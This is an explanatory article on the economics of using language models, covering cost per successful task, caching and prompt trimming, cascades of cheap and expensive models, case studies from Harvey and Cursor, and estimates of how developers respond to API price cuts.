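Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, propose a simple way to include failure in the price. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a developer needs 1/p attempts on average to get one correct answer, so the expected cost of a success is c/p. If each failure also costs an amount h, usually because somebody has to notice it and deal with it, the formula becomes:

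cost per success = (c + (1 − p) × h) ÷ p

One model might cost $0.02 per attempt and succeed 60 per cent of the time, while another might cost $0.10 per attempt and succeed 95 per cent of the time.

| Model | Cost per success if failures cost nothing | Cost per success if each failure costs $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $0.03 | $0.70 |
| Expensive | $0.11 | $0.16 |

If retries are free, the cheap model costs less than a third as much per finished task as the expensive one. It costs more than four times as much when each failure uses a dollar's worth of someone's time. The cheap model becomes the more expensive choice once a failure costs about 12 cents, which is seven seconds of work for a reviewer who earns $60 an hour.

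The comparison is the same whether people check only the failures or every answer, because checking every answer at $1 each adds $1 to both figures, raising them to $1.70 and $1.16. So token prices matter most in work that software can check almost for free, such as code with good tests. The success rate usually matters more when a person has to read the output.

Erol and colleagues found that the best choice of model depended heavily on the task, although the models they tested are now old. For adding two-digit numbers, the small Llama 3.1 8B cost about 0.005 cents per correct answer, and OpenAI's o1 cost nearly two cents. For problems from a difficult mathematics competition, they assumed a human expert would step in wherever that was cheaper than using the model. The average cost per problem was then $14.67 with the cheap GPT-4o mini and $2.03 with the reasoning model o3-mini.

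The formula makes unreliable models look cheaper than they are, because it treats attempts as independent. A model with a 60 per cent success rate might solve the same 60 per cent of problems every time and never solve the others. Retrying would then waste money, and the developer would need a better model or a person for the remaining 40 per cent.

Large companies comparing suppliers may also find that the cheapest cloud depends on the task. The consulting firm BCG found this when it tested text summaries, image captions and speech transcription on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The clouds also bill in different units, such as tokens for text and minutes for speech. BCG recommends comparing the cost of a set amount of work, such as 1,000 summaries or ten hours of audio, which is close to cost per success as long as the company also checks quality.

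### Spending less on the same model

Caching usually saves agent developers the most money, because most of what an agent sends is text it has already sent. At GPT-6.2 Astra's normal rate of $8 per million tokens, the 420,000 input tokens in the 20-step task would cost $3.36. If the developer stores each new piece of text in the cache at $10 per million and reads the rest from it at $0.40 per million, the input costs about 55 cents.

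Developers can lose this saving by accident. For example, a program that puts the current time at the start of every prompt never matches the cache. The founder of an infrastructure company with about 700 people told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that one employee's caching mistake cost around $10,000 in a week.

Anthropic, like Google, halves its rates for batch work, as Finout's *Claude Opus 4.7 Pricing 2026* (2026) notes. Batches suit jobs such as classifying an archive of documents overnight, but agents can rarely use them. Each step an agent takes depends on the result of the previous one, so a 20-step task would have to wait for 20 batches in a row.

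A developer can also trim the prompt by removing old material or replacing it with a summary. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, trained its Composer 2 model to do this during long sessions. According to Vantage's *Cursor's Composer 2*, the model compresses its history to about 1,000 tokens, while older methods leave more than 5,000. Every later step then sends about 4,000 fewer tokens, or about 400,000 fewer over a hundred steps.

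Trimming can cancel out the savings from caching, though. Suppose an agent on GPT-6.2 Astra has 100,000 tokens of cached history, and the developer deletes the oldest 10,000. The remaining 90,000 tokens must be cached again, which costs 90 cents at $10 per million. Reading the full history from the cache would have cost 4 cents. Each later step saves only 0.4 cents, so the deletion takes more than 200 steps to pay for itself. Replacing the whole history with a 1,000-token summary pays off within a step or two, as long as the summary keeps what the agent needs.

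Shortening an agent's prompt can remove information it needs, so the agent may have to read files again or redo its reasoning. *Think or Remember* (2026) tested the effect of discarding an agent's earlier reasoning. In one comparison, this cut costs by 31 per cent with one method of managing the history and raised them by 8 per cent with another. On a different set of tasks, it cut costs with both methods, by 11 and 57 per cent. The experiment was small, with total charges of under $6, but it suggests that developers should measure the effect on their own tasks before assuming a shorter prompt is cheaper.

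The software that directs an agent can affect the cost of a task as much as the model does. It controls how many calls the agent makes, what goes into each prompt and when the agent retries. *Tokens Got 75% Cheaper. Companies Blew Their AI Budgets Anyway* (2026), an article on the news site State of AI, describes a test in which the AI company Writer changed only this software across six models. The cost per task fell by 41 per cent with no loss of quality. A developer with a badly designed agent may therefore save more by fixing it than by switching to a cheaper model.

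### Routers and cascades

Most products receive both easy and hard requests, and using one model for all of them wastes money on the easy ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a complaint that staff at many companies use Claude Opus 4.6 for everything, even emails. Developers can avoid this waste with a router, which sends each request to a suitable model. A router adds little to the bill, but it has to estimate how hard a request is before any model has tried to answer it.

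A cascade sends every request to a cheap model first, checks the answer, and calls an expensive model only if the answer fails. The idea became well known through *FrugalGPT*, a 2023 paper by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who later worked together on the price reversal study. Their system tried a list of models in order until a small scoring model rated an answer good enough.

If the cheap model costs c per request, the expensive one costs C, and the system passes on a share e of the requests, then the expected cost is:

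cost per request = c + e × C

This is less than C only if e is below 1 − c/C. With models that cost $0.02 and $0.10, a cascade saves money if it escalates fewer than 80 per cent of requests. If the cheap model costs half as much as the expensive one, the limit is 50 per cent. Any cost of checking is part of c, so a cascade in which a person reads every answer will rarely be worthwhile.

Together AI, an inference host, ran GLM-5.3 and Claude Fable 5 on 113 programming tasks, and its results show how much a cascade can save under good conditions. Both models solved 88 of the tasks, GLM alone solved 11, Fable alone solved 7, and neither solved the other 7. A perfect cascade would try GLM on everything and pass its 14 failures to Fable, which would solve half of them. That would bring the total to 106 solved tasks, compared with 95 for Fable alone. Together AI puts Fable's cost per task at 5.4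 times GLM's. At that ratio, the cascade would cost 31 per cent as much as using Fable for everything.

Together AI earns money by hosting open-weight models such as GLM. The test conditions were also close to ideal for a cascade. The cheap model was slightly better than the expensive one on these tasks, and the benchmark's grading identified every failure, whereas a real product often has no such grading.

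### Errors that nobody notices

A cascade calls the expensive model only when its check detects a failure. When the check misses an error, the customer gets the wrong answer and the developer pays less than if the error had been caught, so a developer who looks only at spending will mistake a bad check for a saving.

In the earlier example, the cheap model gets 40 out of 100 requests wrong. Suppose that each wrong answer that reaches a customer costs the company $1, and that the expensive model still gets 95 per cent of the escalated requests right. The 95 per cent figure is generous, because escalated requests are probably harder than average.

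| System, for 100 requests | Model bill | Wrong answers that reach customers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive model only | $10.00 | 5 | $15.00 |
| Cascade that catches all 40 errors | $6.00 | 2 | $8.00 |
| Cascade that catches 30 of the 40 | $5.00 | 11.5 | $16.50 |

The cascade with the worse check has the smallest bill but the highest total cost. In law or medicine, where one mistake can cost far more than a dollar, even the very few errors that a good check misses could cancel the saving.

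Asking the cheap model to check its own work does not seem to help. The inference host Fireworks AI tested GLM-5.2 on two programming benchmarks, with and without a reviewer that read the work before the model finished. Without a reviewer, GLM-5.2 succeeded on 59 per cent of tasks on one benchmark and 76 per cent on the other. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the reviewer, those rates rose to 66 and 80 per cent. With a second copy of GLM-5.2 as the reviewer, they fell to 58 and 72 per cent. Each test had fewer than a hundred tasks, so the small drops may be chance, but self-review did not produce the gain that review by Opus did.

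Having a model review work costs much less than having it do the whole task. On the second benchmark, GLM with Opus as its reviewer cost $3.50 per task and solved about as many tasks as Opus alone, which cost $6.61 per task. Also consulting the reviewer before the work began roughly doubled the number of calls to it and, in nearly every test, brought no improvement.

### Harvey's legal assistant

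In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American companies were cutting costs by mixing expensive and cheap models. One of its examples was Harvey, a start-up that sells AI tools to lawyers. Harvey used GLM-5.2 for everyday tasks and gave it a tool for calling Claude Fable 5 when a task seemed too hard, according to 凤凰网's *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了* (2026), a Chinese account of the report. This works like a cascade, except that the cheap model decides when to call the expensive one. The weak results of self-review are a reason to be cautious about relying on that decision.

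Constantin (2026) reports in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* that model costs had pushed Harvey's gross margin down to about minus 50 per cent by June, so the company had good reason to look for savings. The *Journal* gives no cost or quality figures for its example, but Fireworks AI published some from an earlier test with Harvey that used older models. The test had 100 legal tasks, and a task passed only if the document met all its criteria. The last column shows the cost divided by the number of passes.

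| Model or combination | Cost of 100 tasks | Tasks passed | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 after extra training on legal tasks | $84 | 15 | $5.60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $75 | 11 | $6.82 |
| GLM 5.1 | $121 | 12 | $10.08 |
| GLM 5.1 with Opus 4.7 as adviser | $368 | 18 | $20.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | $560 | 11 | $50.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $954 | 14 | $68.14 |

The combination of GLM and Opus passed four more tasks in 100 than Opus alone, for 39 per cent of the cost. The difference in tasks passed could easily be due to chance, but the difference in cost is much too large for that. Fireworks has a commercial interest in this result because it sells access to open-weight models.

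It is less clear whether the adviser was worth adding to GLM. It produced six more passes for an extra $247, or about $41 each, which doubled the average cost per pass from about $10 to $20. A law firm would have a lawyer correct failed documents rather than rerun the model until they passed, so the adviser is worth adding if finding and fixing the problems in a failed document would take more than $41 of a lawyer's time. That seems likely for most legal work. Even the best combination failed 82 of 100 tasks, so lawyers' time would probably make up most of the total cost whichever model the firm used.

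The cheapest passes came from Kimi K2.6 after extra training, although the $84 excludes the cost of that training. Harvey has since worked with Fireworks to train Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 for long legal tasks, producing a new model called Harvey Tenet.

### Cursor's planners and workers

The *Journal*'s other example was a test by Cursor in which one set of models did a large programming job for a little over $10,000 and another did it for $1,339. Lin explains in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, on Cursor's site, that the agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Press accounts mistakenly described the job as building a web browser, which Cursor had done in an earlier experiment.

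Cursor divided the job between planners, which split it into small pieces, and workers, which wrote the code. The run cost $10,565 with GPT-5.5 in both roles, and $1,339 with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 as worker. Both versions eventually passed every test in a large set that the agents had never seen.

| Models | Planners | Workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in both roles | $1,192 | $9,373 | $10,565 |
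| Opus 4.8 as planner, Composer 2.5 as worker | $928 | $411 | $1,339 |

Almost all of the saving came from the workers, which used most of the tokens in every run. Planning cost about the same in both cases. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a developer can keep an expensive model for the few decisions that need it and still cut most of the bill.

Cursor ran this test itself, and it sells Composer. The test also changed the planner and worker models at the same time, so the figures don't show what GPT-5.5 would have cost as a planner for Composer workers. The job suited cheap worker models unusually well, since SQLite has a detailed manual and a database query has a definite right answer. A product with vague requirements would give the planner more to do and leave more errors for people to find.

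Cursor's results also show why developers have to test planner and worker models together. When Claude Fable 5 replaced Opus 4.8 as the planner, planning cost slightly less because Fable used far fewer tokens, even though its price per token was about twice as high. But the Composer workers then used several times as many tokens as they had with Opus, and the whole run cost substantially more.

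## How strongly do developers respond when a price changes?

Developers who follow prices closely can cut their bills severalfold, but a cheap model benefits only if many of them switch to it. The best available estimates suggest that when one seller cuts its price by 10 per cent, its usage on OpenRouter rises by roughly 10 per cent. A very large, well-publicised discount can produce a stronger response.

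The evidence is limited because the prices of popular models hardly changed before mid-2026. Most of the data also come from OpenRouter, where switching models is easy and many customers are start-ups, so large companies may respond less to price changes.

### Hosts of the same open-weight model

The most careful estimate uses data from hosts that sell the same open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues recorded how many tokens each host processed for each model on each day of 2025 for which they had data, along with the host's price, speed, delay and maximum prompt length. This gave them 32,539 observations. They estimated the elasticity three times, narrowing the comparison each time. The ranges in the table are based on their standard errors.

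| What they compared | Elasticity | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All models and hosts on the same day | 0.55 | 0.37–0.73 |
| Hosts of the same model | 1.08 | 0.71–1.45 |
| Each host's price changes, relative to other hosts of the same model that day | 1.11 | 0.68–1.54 |

The estimate of 0.55 is too low because it comes from comparing good, expensive models with weaker, cheaper ones. Comparing hosts of the same model solves this problem, but a cheap host might also be more reliable or better known and win customers for that reason. The last comparison removes permanent differences between hosts by measuring whether a host gains tokens when its price falls relative to its competitors'.

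An elasticity of 1.11 is surprisingly low for a product that is nearly the same at every host. At that elasticity, a host that halved its price would slightly more than double the tokens it sells. If all developers shopped around, the host would win almost all of its competitors' customers by halving its price.

The blogger whoisnnamdi points out in *Tokens Aren't Fungible* that with an elasticity near one, a price cut leaves a seller's revenue about the same. At an elasticity of 1.11, a host that cuts its price by 10 per cent sells 12 per cent more tokens and earns 1 per cent more revenue. Its profit rises only if the extra tokens cost it less than about a tenth of what it charges for them. A host with idle servers might meet that condition, but one that has to rent more would not. Yet hosts of open-weight models change their prices often. Either they have plenty of idle capacity, or they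 expect customers to keep arriving long after the cut, which a comparison of daily figures would mostly miss.

Hosts also choose when to change their prices, which could bias the estimate in either direction. Price cuts will look ineffective if hosts make them because customers are leaving, and more effective than they are if hosts add servers and fix outages in the same week.

OpenRouter's routing software may account for part of the response to price, but Demirer and colleagues do not say how many requests it affects. Suppose the software routes half of the tokens, with an elasticity of 2, and the other half come from developers who name a host, with an elasticity of 0.22. The average would be 1.11, even though the developers who chose for themselves barely responded to price. A host that raises its price loses the business either way, but the estimate would be a poor guide to how developers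 respond when they buy directly from a provider, without a router.

### Whole product lines

Hosts compete to run the same model, so their elasticity is weak evidence about whether developers switch between models. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student study at New York University's Stern School of Business, tried to measure that switching with 27 weeks of data from August 2025 to February 2026. The sample covered 53 models from 11 providers, including closed models.

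Lisk had to work around fixed prices, because changes in a model's own price over time made up only 0.02 per cent of the variation in price. The rest came from permanent differences between models. Lisk therefore grouped the models into 20 product lines, such as one provider's flagship models or its cheapest ones, and used the average price customers paid for each line. Changes over time then made up 23 per cent of the variation.

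A serious drawback of this solution is that the average price depends partly on customers' choices. If a product line contains one model at $1 per million tokens and another at $3, with equal use, the average price is $2. If customers move until the cheaper model has three quarters of the use, the average falls to $1.50, although neither price has changed. Lisk tries to correct for this by using only the price variation associated with the competition each line faced, measured by the number of rival products and the quality scores of other models. The correction works only if these factors affect demand solely through price, which is doubtful because a provider with strong models elsewhere in its range may attract customers by reputation alone.

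Lisk then fitted a nested logit model, a standard tool for estimating how buyers choose among competing products. It puts similar products into groups, here open-weight and closed, and allows buyers to switch more readily within a group than between groups. Leaving out the controls, the equation is:

ln(s) − ln(s₀) = α × ln(p) + σ × ln(s_g)

Here s is the product line's share of the whole market, s₀ is the share of everything outside OpenRouter, p is the line's average price, and s_g is the line's share of its own group. α measures the effect of price, and σ measures how closely products in the same group compete, from 0 (no more closely than with products outside it) to 1 (perfect substitutes).

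Lisk estimated α at −0.21 and σ at 0.78. For a product line with a tiny market share, the elasticity is |α| / (1 − σ), or about 0.96. It is smaller for large lines because their competitors have fewer customers left to win over. The average elasticity, weighted by tokens, was 0.78. Lisk also found that buyers rarely moved between open-weight and closed models when prices changed.

Nobody knows how large the market outside OpenRouter is, so Lisk had to assume a size, and the estimated elasticity depends heavily on that assumption.

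| Assumed share of the market outside OpenRouter | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| 33% | 1.10 |
| 50% (Lisk's main assumption) | 0.78 |
| 60% | 1.21 |
| 67% | The model breaks down |

The estimate falls and then rises as the assumed market size increases, which suggests that the data do not determine it precisely. Even 67 per cent may be too low, since many developers buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a large cloud provider.

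An elasticity of 0.78 would also be odd for a profitable business, because a provider that raised its price by 10 per cent would lose only about 7 per cent of its use, and so would earn more revenue while serving fewer tokens. Lisk suggests that providers keep prices low to win users who will later find it hard to leave. That may be right, but the estimate could also be too low. Lisk describes the figure as suggestive, and it is best to treat it as weak support for an elasticity of around one.

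### Comparisons that involve no price change

Two reports by companies that sell AI give much lower figures and conclude that customers care little about price. Neither figure measures what happens when a price changes.

Aubakirova and colleagues plotted each model's use on OpenRouter against its average cost per million tokens. A 10 per cent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, and they called demand "relatively price-inelastic". But the plot compares models that also differ in quality, so it doesn't measure how developers respond when one model's price changes. In their data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 13 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash and had about one and a half times the use, because programmers paid more for a better programming model.

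Heavy use can also lower a model's average cost, because frequent requests make more use of cached text, so cost and usage affect each other. Aubakirova and colleagues say they did not try to establish cause and effect. The flat line is good evidence that many developers will pay for an expensive model, but it cannot show how many would leave if the price rose.

The other low figure comes from *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) sorted a million API requests from August 2025 by type of task, using the US government's catalogue of occupational tasks, and compared how often customers used Claude for each type with what it cost. Across broad occupations, a 1 per cent higher cost went with about 3 per cent more use. Computing tasks, for example, cost over 50 per cent more than sales tasks and were far more common. But among more similar tasks, a 1 per cent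 higher cost went with 0.29 per cent less use.

Appel and colleagues infer that a 10 per cent fall in the cost of a task would raise its use by only about 3 per cent. However, every customer paid the same list price per token whatever the task, and some tasks cost more only because they used more tokens. The estimate therefore comes from comparing cheaper and more expensive tasks at a fixed token price. Cheaper tasks may be more common for many reasons besides their cost, and the comparison leaves out customers who stopped using the models altogether.

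The sample also contains only companies that had already accepted Claude's prices. The report acknowledges in a footnote that its analysis does not test whether customers respond to competitors' prices. The main text's claim that cost plays "an immaterial role" in how companies use AI is therefore stronger than the analysis supports.

### The GPT-5.6 discounts

OpenAI's price cuts in the summer of 2026 provide a much better test. The company launched GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol on 9 July. From 27 July, it halved the price of Luna and Terra for OpenRouter customers, and on 30 July it cut their list prices by 80 and 20 per cent respectively. Sol stayed at full price until 17 August, so it is a rough guide to what might have happened to the other two without a discount.

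| Dates in 2026 | Luna, % of launch price | Terra, % of launch price | Sol, % of launch price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–26 July | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 27–29 July | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 30 July–14 August | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 15–16 August | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 17–20 August | 20 | 80 | 50 |

OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use before the discount with use during it, from 27 July to 14 August. Luna's daily tokens rose 13.8-fold and Terra's 5.6-fold, while Sol's rose only 11%, from 71.2 billion to 79.1 billion.

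With changes this large, dividing one percentage by another gives a meaningless answer. (Luna's use rose by 1,280 per cent and its price fell by 90 per cent, which would suggest an elasticity of 14.) Logarithms give a consistent figure:

elasticity = ln(growth in use relative to Sol) ÷ ln(old price ÷ new price)

Luna's growth relative to Sol was 13.8 ÷ 1.11, or 12.4, and its price fell tenfold, so its elasticity is ln(12.4) ÷ ln(10), or about 1.1. Terra's growth relative to Sol was 5.0 and its price fell by a factor of 2.5, so its elasticity is about 1.8. These figures are calculated as if the full discount applied throughout. Allowing for the three days at half price raises Luna's elasticity to 1.2 and leaves Terra's at about 1.8.

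Buyers also spent more in total on each model. One model's price fell to a tenth of its earlier level, but buyers used 13.8 times as many tokens, so they spent about 1.4 times as much. Terra's buyers spent about 2.2 times as much as before.

These elasticities are probably overestimates, because Terra and Luna were less than three weeks old when the discounts began, and new models often gain users for weeks as developers test them. Sol's growth is a reasonable but imperfect guide to how much Terra and Luna would have grown at full price. Developers may adopt a provider's best model immediately and its smaller ones later, and the discounts may have reduced Sol's growth by drawing some work away from it. The next table shows how the elasticities change with different assumptions about growth at full price.

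| Growth in use without the discount | Luna's elasticity | Terra's elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.11-fold (same as Sol) | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 2-fold | 0.8 | 1.1 |

If the use of both models would have doubled anyway, Luna's elasticity falls below one. The two models together also had only 0.7 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens before the discount, so a handful of large customers could have multiplied that figure and counted for as much as thousands of small ones.

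Some customers may also have kept using Luna but changed where they bought it. The list-price cut applied on other platforms too, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) confirms for Amazon's cloud, but the halved price was an OpenRouter promotion. In early August, Luna therefore cost half as much on OpenRouter as on Amazon. A developer who moved existing work from Amazon to OpenRouter would have added to the 13.8-fold rise without using Luna any more than before.

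Even so, other factors probably don't explain the whole effect. Use of Terra and Luna jumped as soon as their discount began, while use of Sol stayed nearly flat. When Sol got its own 50 per cent discount on 17 August, its use also jumped immediately. Developers on OpenRouter clearly respond to a deep price cut within days.

### Where the extra use came from

During the discount, Terra and Luna's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent. Rival providers lost 5.3 percentage points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so about three quarters of the gain came from rivals. New model releases seem to have quite a different effect. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, which summarises a workshop where Demirer's co-author Andrey Fradkin presented, reports that new models rarely draw demand from other companies' models.

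The two results can be reconciled because a company's share can fall even when use of its models does not. OpenRouter also reports that use of models from outside OpenAI rose slightly during the discount. Since rivals' combined share fell from 92.9 to 87.6 per cent, total tokens must have grown by at least 6 per cent. Rivals as a group lost share because OpenAI grew faster. Anthropic was an exception, since its use did not rise, but that may have had other causes.

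So some work may have moved from rivals to OpenAI, and some was new to OpenRouter. The totals can't show how much of each. To find out, OpenRouter would have to check whether individual customers who started using Luna cut back on other models.

### After the discount ended

OpenRouter reports that "users stuck around" after the promotion ended on 14 August. Of more than 100,000 customers who used Terra or Luna during the promotion, 32 per cent used them again in the following six days, and 18 per cent used them at least as heavily as before.

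This is weaker evidence of loyalty than it sounds, because the list-price cuts remained after the promotion ended. Luna's price doubled on 15 August, but it was still 80 per cent below its launch price, at 20 cents per million input tokens according to Axios. Terra was still 20 per cent cheaper than at launch. Customers therefore never had to decide whether to keep using either model at its launch price. On the other hand, six days is a short time, and some customers who seemed to have left may have come back later.

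However, customers used 38 per cent more Terra and Luna tokens per day in total after the promotion than during it, even though both prices had doubled. In a post on 28 August, OpenRouter attributed the increase mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers. Some of them may have tested the models during the discount and moved their main workload only afterwards. If so, the discount did attract them, and the 13.8-fold figure leaves out part of the response. Others may have increased their use for reasons unrelated to the price.

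### Why the estimates differ

The estimated price elasticity is 1.11 for hosts of the same model and perhaps 1.8 for the model Terra, even though hosts should have a higher elasticity than models.

How strongly developers respond probably depends largely on the size of the price change. Switching takes about the same amount of work whether the saving is large or small. Suppose a developer spends $50 a month on a model, and testing and adopting another model at the same price would take $100 worth of time. If the other model becomes 10 per cent cheaper, the developer saves $5 a month and needs 20 months to recover the cost of switching. By then both models will probably be obsolete. If it becomes 90 per cent cheaper, the developer saves $45 a month and recovers the cost in just over two months. Many developers will therefore ignore small price cuts and respond to a large one all at once.

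MIT FutureTech was surprised that older models often keep their users on OpenRouter, where switching takes very little technical effort, and suggested that testing a new model might take more work than it seems to. That work could also explain why developers responded only weakly to price in Lisk's data, in which prices hardly moved.

Publicity also matters. OpenAI's cuts made the news, whereas a small host's new price may appear only on the model's page. It may also have helped that the GPT-5.6 models were new, since many developers were already testing them and had not yet written prompts for them or chosen an alternative.

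An elasticity of around one is therefore a reasonable guess for a modest price change by an established seller on OpenRouter. A deep cut to the price of a new model may well bring a larger response, but the only good example lasted 19 days. Neither figure is a sound basis for predicting what a bank with a yearly contract would do.

### Does cheaper inference raise total spending?

Many people in the industry believe that the Jevons effect applies to AI, so that falling prices will raise total spending. In a guide to AI costs, for example, the FinOps Foundation, an industry body for managing technology costs, attributes rising corporate spending to "elastic demand".

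The GPT-5.6 discounts raised spending on the discounted models, but that doesn't show whether total spending on AI rose. Suppose a developer who uses 100 million tokens a day on a rival model at $1 per million moves all of this work to Luna at 10 cents per million. The developer's spending on Luna rises from nothing to $10 a day, but their total spending falls from $100 to $10. If enough of Luna's new customers were like this one, the discount reduced total spending on AI.

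Demirer and colleagues argue against a short-run Jevons effect on the same grounds, since the estimated elasticity of 1.11 for a single host includes customers taken from its competitors. The argument is sound, but the estimate has a wide margin of error. If a host's true elasticity were 1.5, the market's could still be above one.

New releases offer some evidence that cheap models attract new work. Demirer and colleagues found that after Google released the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, total use on OpenRouter grew along with use of the model, and rival models lost little. In August, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 was the only major release followed by an unusual jump in total tokens. But whoisnnamdi notes that Grok was free at times. A free model can add a lot of tokens without adding any spending, and it may attract people to OpenRouter who were paying for AI elsewhere.

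The main evidence for a Jevons effect across the whole market is data on corporate spending. *Elastic Expectations* (Flight, 2026), a note to investors from the trading firm Citadel Securities, reports that average token prices fell by 40 per cent between the end of June and mid-August 2026. In July, AI spending per employee rose by 9 per cent at the median company, by 25 per cent among the top tenth of companies by that measure, and by 49 per cent among the top hundredth. The spending data cover more than 70,000 customers of Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software. Flight also notes that the price of renting AI chips recovered from its June low while token prices kept falling, as it would if cheaper tokens were increasing demand for chips.

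Spending on tokens was already growing very fast before prices fell, so a rise in spending afterwards is weak evidence that demand is elastic. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that the average business's monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, or about 24 per cent a month. For most of that time, the average price that developers paid on OpenRouter was roughly flat. Ramp's measure differs slightly from Flight's, which also includes subscriptions and rented chips. Still, a rise of 25 per cent in one month is about the rate at which companies' spending had been growing without lower average prices.

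The dates don't match well either. The 40 per cent fall in price runs to mid-August, but the spending figures stop at the end of July, when OpenAI had only just cut its list prices.

Average prices can also fall because buyers choose cheaper models, the same problem that affects Lisk's product lines. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that the average price Ramp's customers paid had fallen since the start of August by 38 per cent for OpenAI's tokens, to 48 cents per million, and by 22 per cent for Anthropic's, to 90 cents. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, reports in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that the most powerful models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53 per cent in August to 45 per cent. Some businesses had told Ramp they were making cheaper models the default for all their staff. To the extent that companies lowered their average price by switching models to save money,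 it would be wrong to count any later growth in their spending as a response to a price cut.

Demand could respond much more strongly over several years than over a few weeks. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a theoretical paper, divides companies' response to cheaper tokens into running existing systems more often and redesigning them to use more tokens per task. It treats redesign as the more important part. Short-run estimates would miss nearly all of the redesign, because companies rarely rebuild a product within a week of a price cut.

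AT&T's token use may have grown partly because prices fell. According to the FinOps Foundation, the company went from about 8 billion to 27 billion tokens a day after it introduced systems in which several agents work together. These systems would have been very expensive at 2023 prices, so cheaper tokens probably helped make them possible. But they also needed models that could work reliably as agents, which did not exist in 2023, and AT&T's figures don't show how much of the growth came from each cause.

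Buyers can also respond to falling prices by choosing better models rather than using more tokens. Demirer and colleagues found that the median token on OpenRouter came from a model scoring 0.30 on an index of benchmark results in January 2025, and from one scoring 0.44 by the end of the year. Three of the same economists concluded in a later article that firms "are upgrading to more capable models as prices fall" (quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*). Upgrading keeps spending up even when token use stays the same, so an elasticity based on tokens alone understates the long-run effect on spending.

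A rough calculation shows that the Jevons claim depends on how much spending would have grown at constant prices. Roodman and Bye estimated that the price of a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year, which happens to match the 13-fold rise in spending that Ramp reported. If spending would have grown 13-fold anyway, because of better models and new users, the fall in price added nothing and the long-run elasticity is exactly one. If it would have grown only fivefold, lower prices multiplied it by another 2.6, and the elasticity is about 1.4. If it would have grown 20-fold, cheaper inference held spending down and the elasticity is below one. Nobody has measured this growth at constant prices, and it is particularly hard to guess for a period in which agents first became useful.

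## Why do many buyers pay more when a cheaper model scores as well?

In 2025, an open-weight model typically cost just over a tenth as much as a closed model with the same benchmark score, yet closed models kept most of the market. If developers cared only about price and scores, open-weight models should have taken most of it.

Demirer and colleagues measured the gap by comparing the input prices of 152 models, adjusting for their scores on an index of eight benchmarks. Open-weight models were 85 to 91 per cent cheaper than closed ones, depending on whether the comparison also adjusted for factors such as a model's age and developer. Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August, then fell back to 25 per cent by December. Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that the share stayed below 30 per cent, but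 this is inconsistent with their weekly figures. They attribute the fall to popular closed models from xAI, such as Grok Code Fast 1, which was free at times.

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) also used OpenRouter data but found that open-weight models had a lower share of tokens, between 15 and 30 per cent from May to September. Different treatment of free models might explain some of the difference. On average, open-weight models had about 21 per cent of tokens but only 4 per cent of spending.

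### What buyers could have saved

Nagle and Yue calculated how much buyers would have saved by switching from closed models to open-weight models that cost less and scored higher on a benchmark. For each closed model and each week from June to August 2025, they checked whether such an alternative existed and, if so, worked out the bill as if it had handled all of the closed model's tokens. They repeated the calculation with four benchmarks and three ways of choosing between alternatives: the highest score, the lowest price and the best ratio of score to price.

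For example, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B scored 75 per cent on the science test GPQA, compared with 67 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A billion input tokens cost $180 with Qwen and $2,000 with GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 was used far more.

Across OpenRouter, spending would have fallen by 57 to 80 per cent, with a median of 71 per cent. Nagle and Yue applied the median to their $35.1 billion estimate of the whole market in 2025 and concluded that buyers were forgoing savings of $24.8 billion a year.

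That total is probably much too high. The market estimate relies on a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which Nagle and Yue read as showing that buyers spent $8.6 billion in the first half of 2025. Demirer and colleagues cite the same survey for spending that rose from $3.5 billion at the start of the year to $8.4 billion by the middle. Those figures look like yearly rates. If spending kept growing at that pace, the total for 2025 would be about $9.5 billion and the saving about $6.7 billion.

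Nagle and Yue's two other methods produce even larger estimates of the market, but they scale up from OpenAI's revenue and Google's tokens on OpenRouter. In one September week, buyers on OpenRouter spent over seven times as much on Anthropic's models as on OpenAI's. If most of OpenAI's customers buy from it directly, scaling up from its OpenRouter revenue overstates the size of the market.

The calculation of the percentage saving also favors open-weight models. Nagle and Yue assume that the new model would use the same number of tokens as the old one, although token use on the same task can differ severalfold between models. They price all input at the full rate, but developers often pay a tenth of that for cached text. In each run, they also count a model as better if it scores higher on the one benchmark used, even if it scores lower on the other three.

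Many buyers could have made some of the saving by switching to a cheaper closed model instead of an open-weight one. Nagle and Yue estimate that without open-weight models, total spending would have been only 1 to 3.5 per cent higher, because few people used them and those who did could have moved to cheap closed models such as Google's Flash-Lite series.

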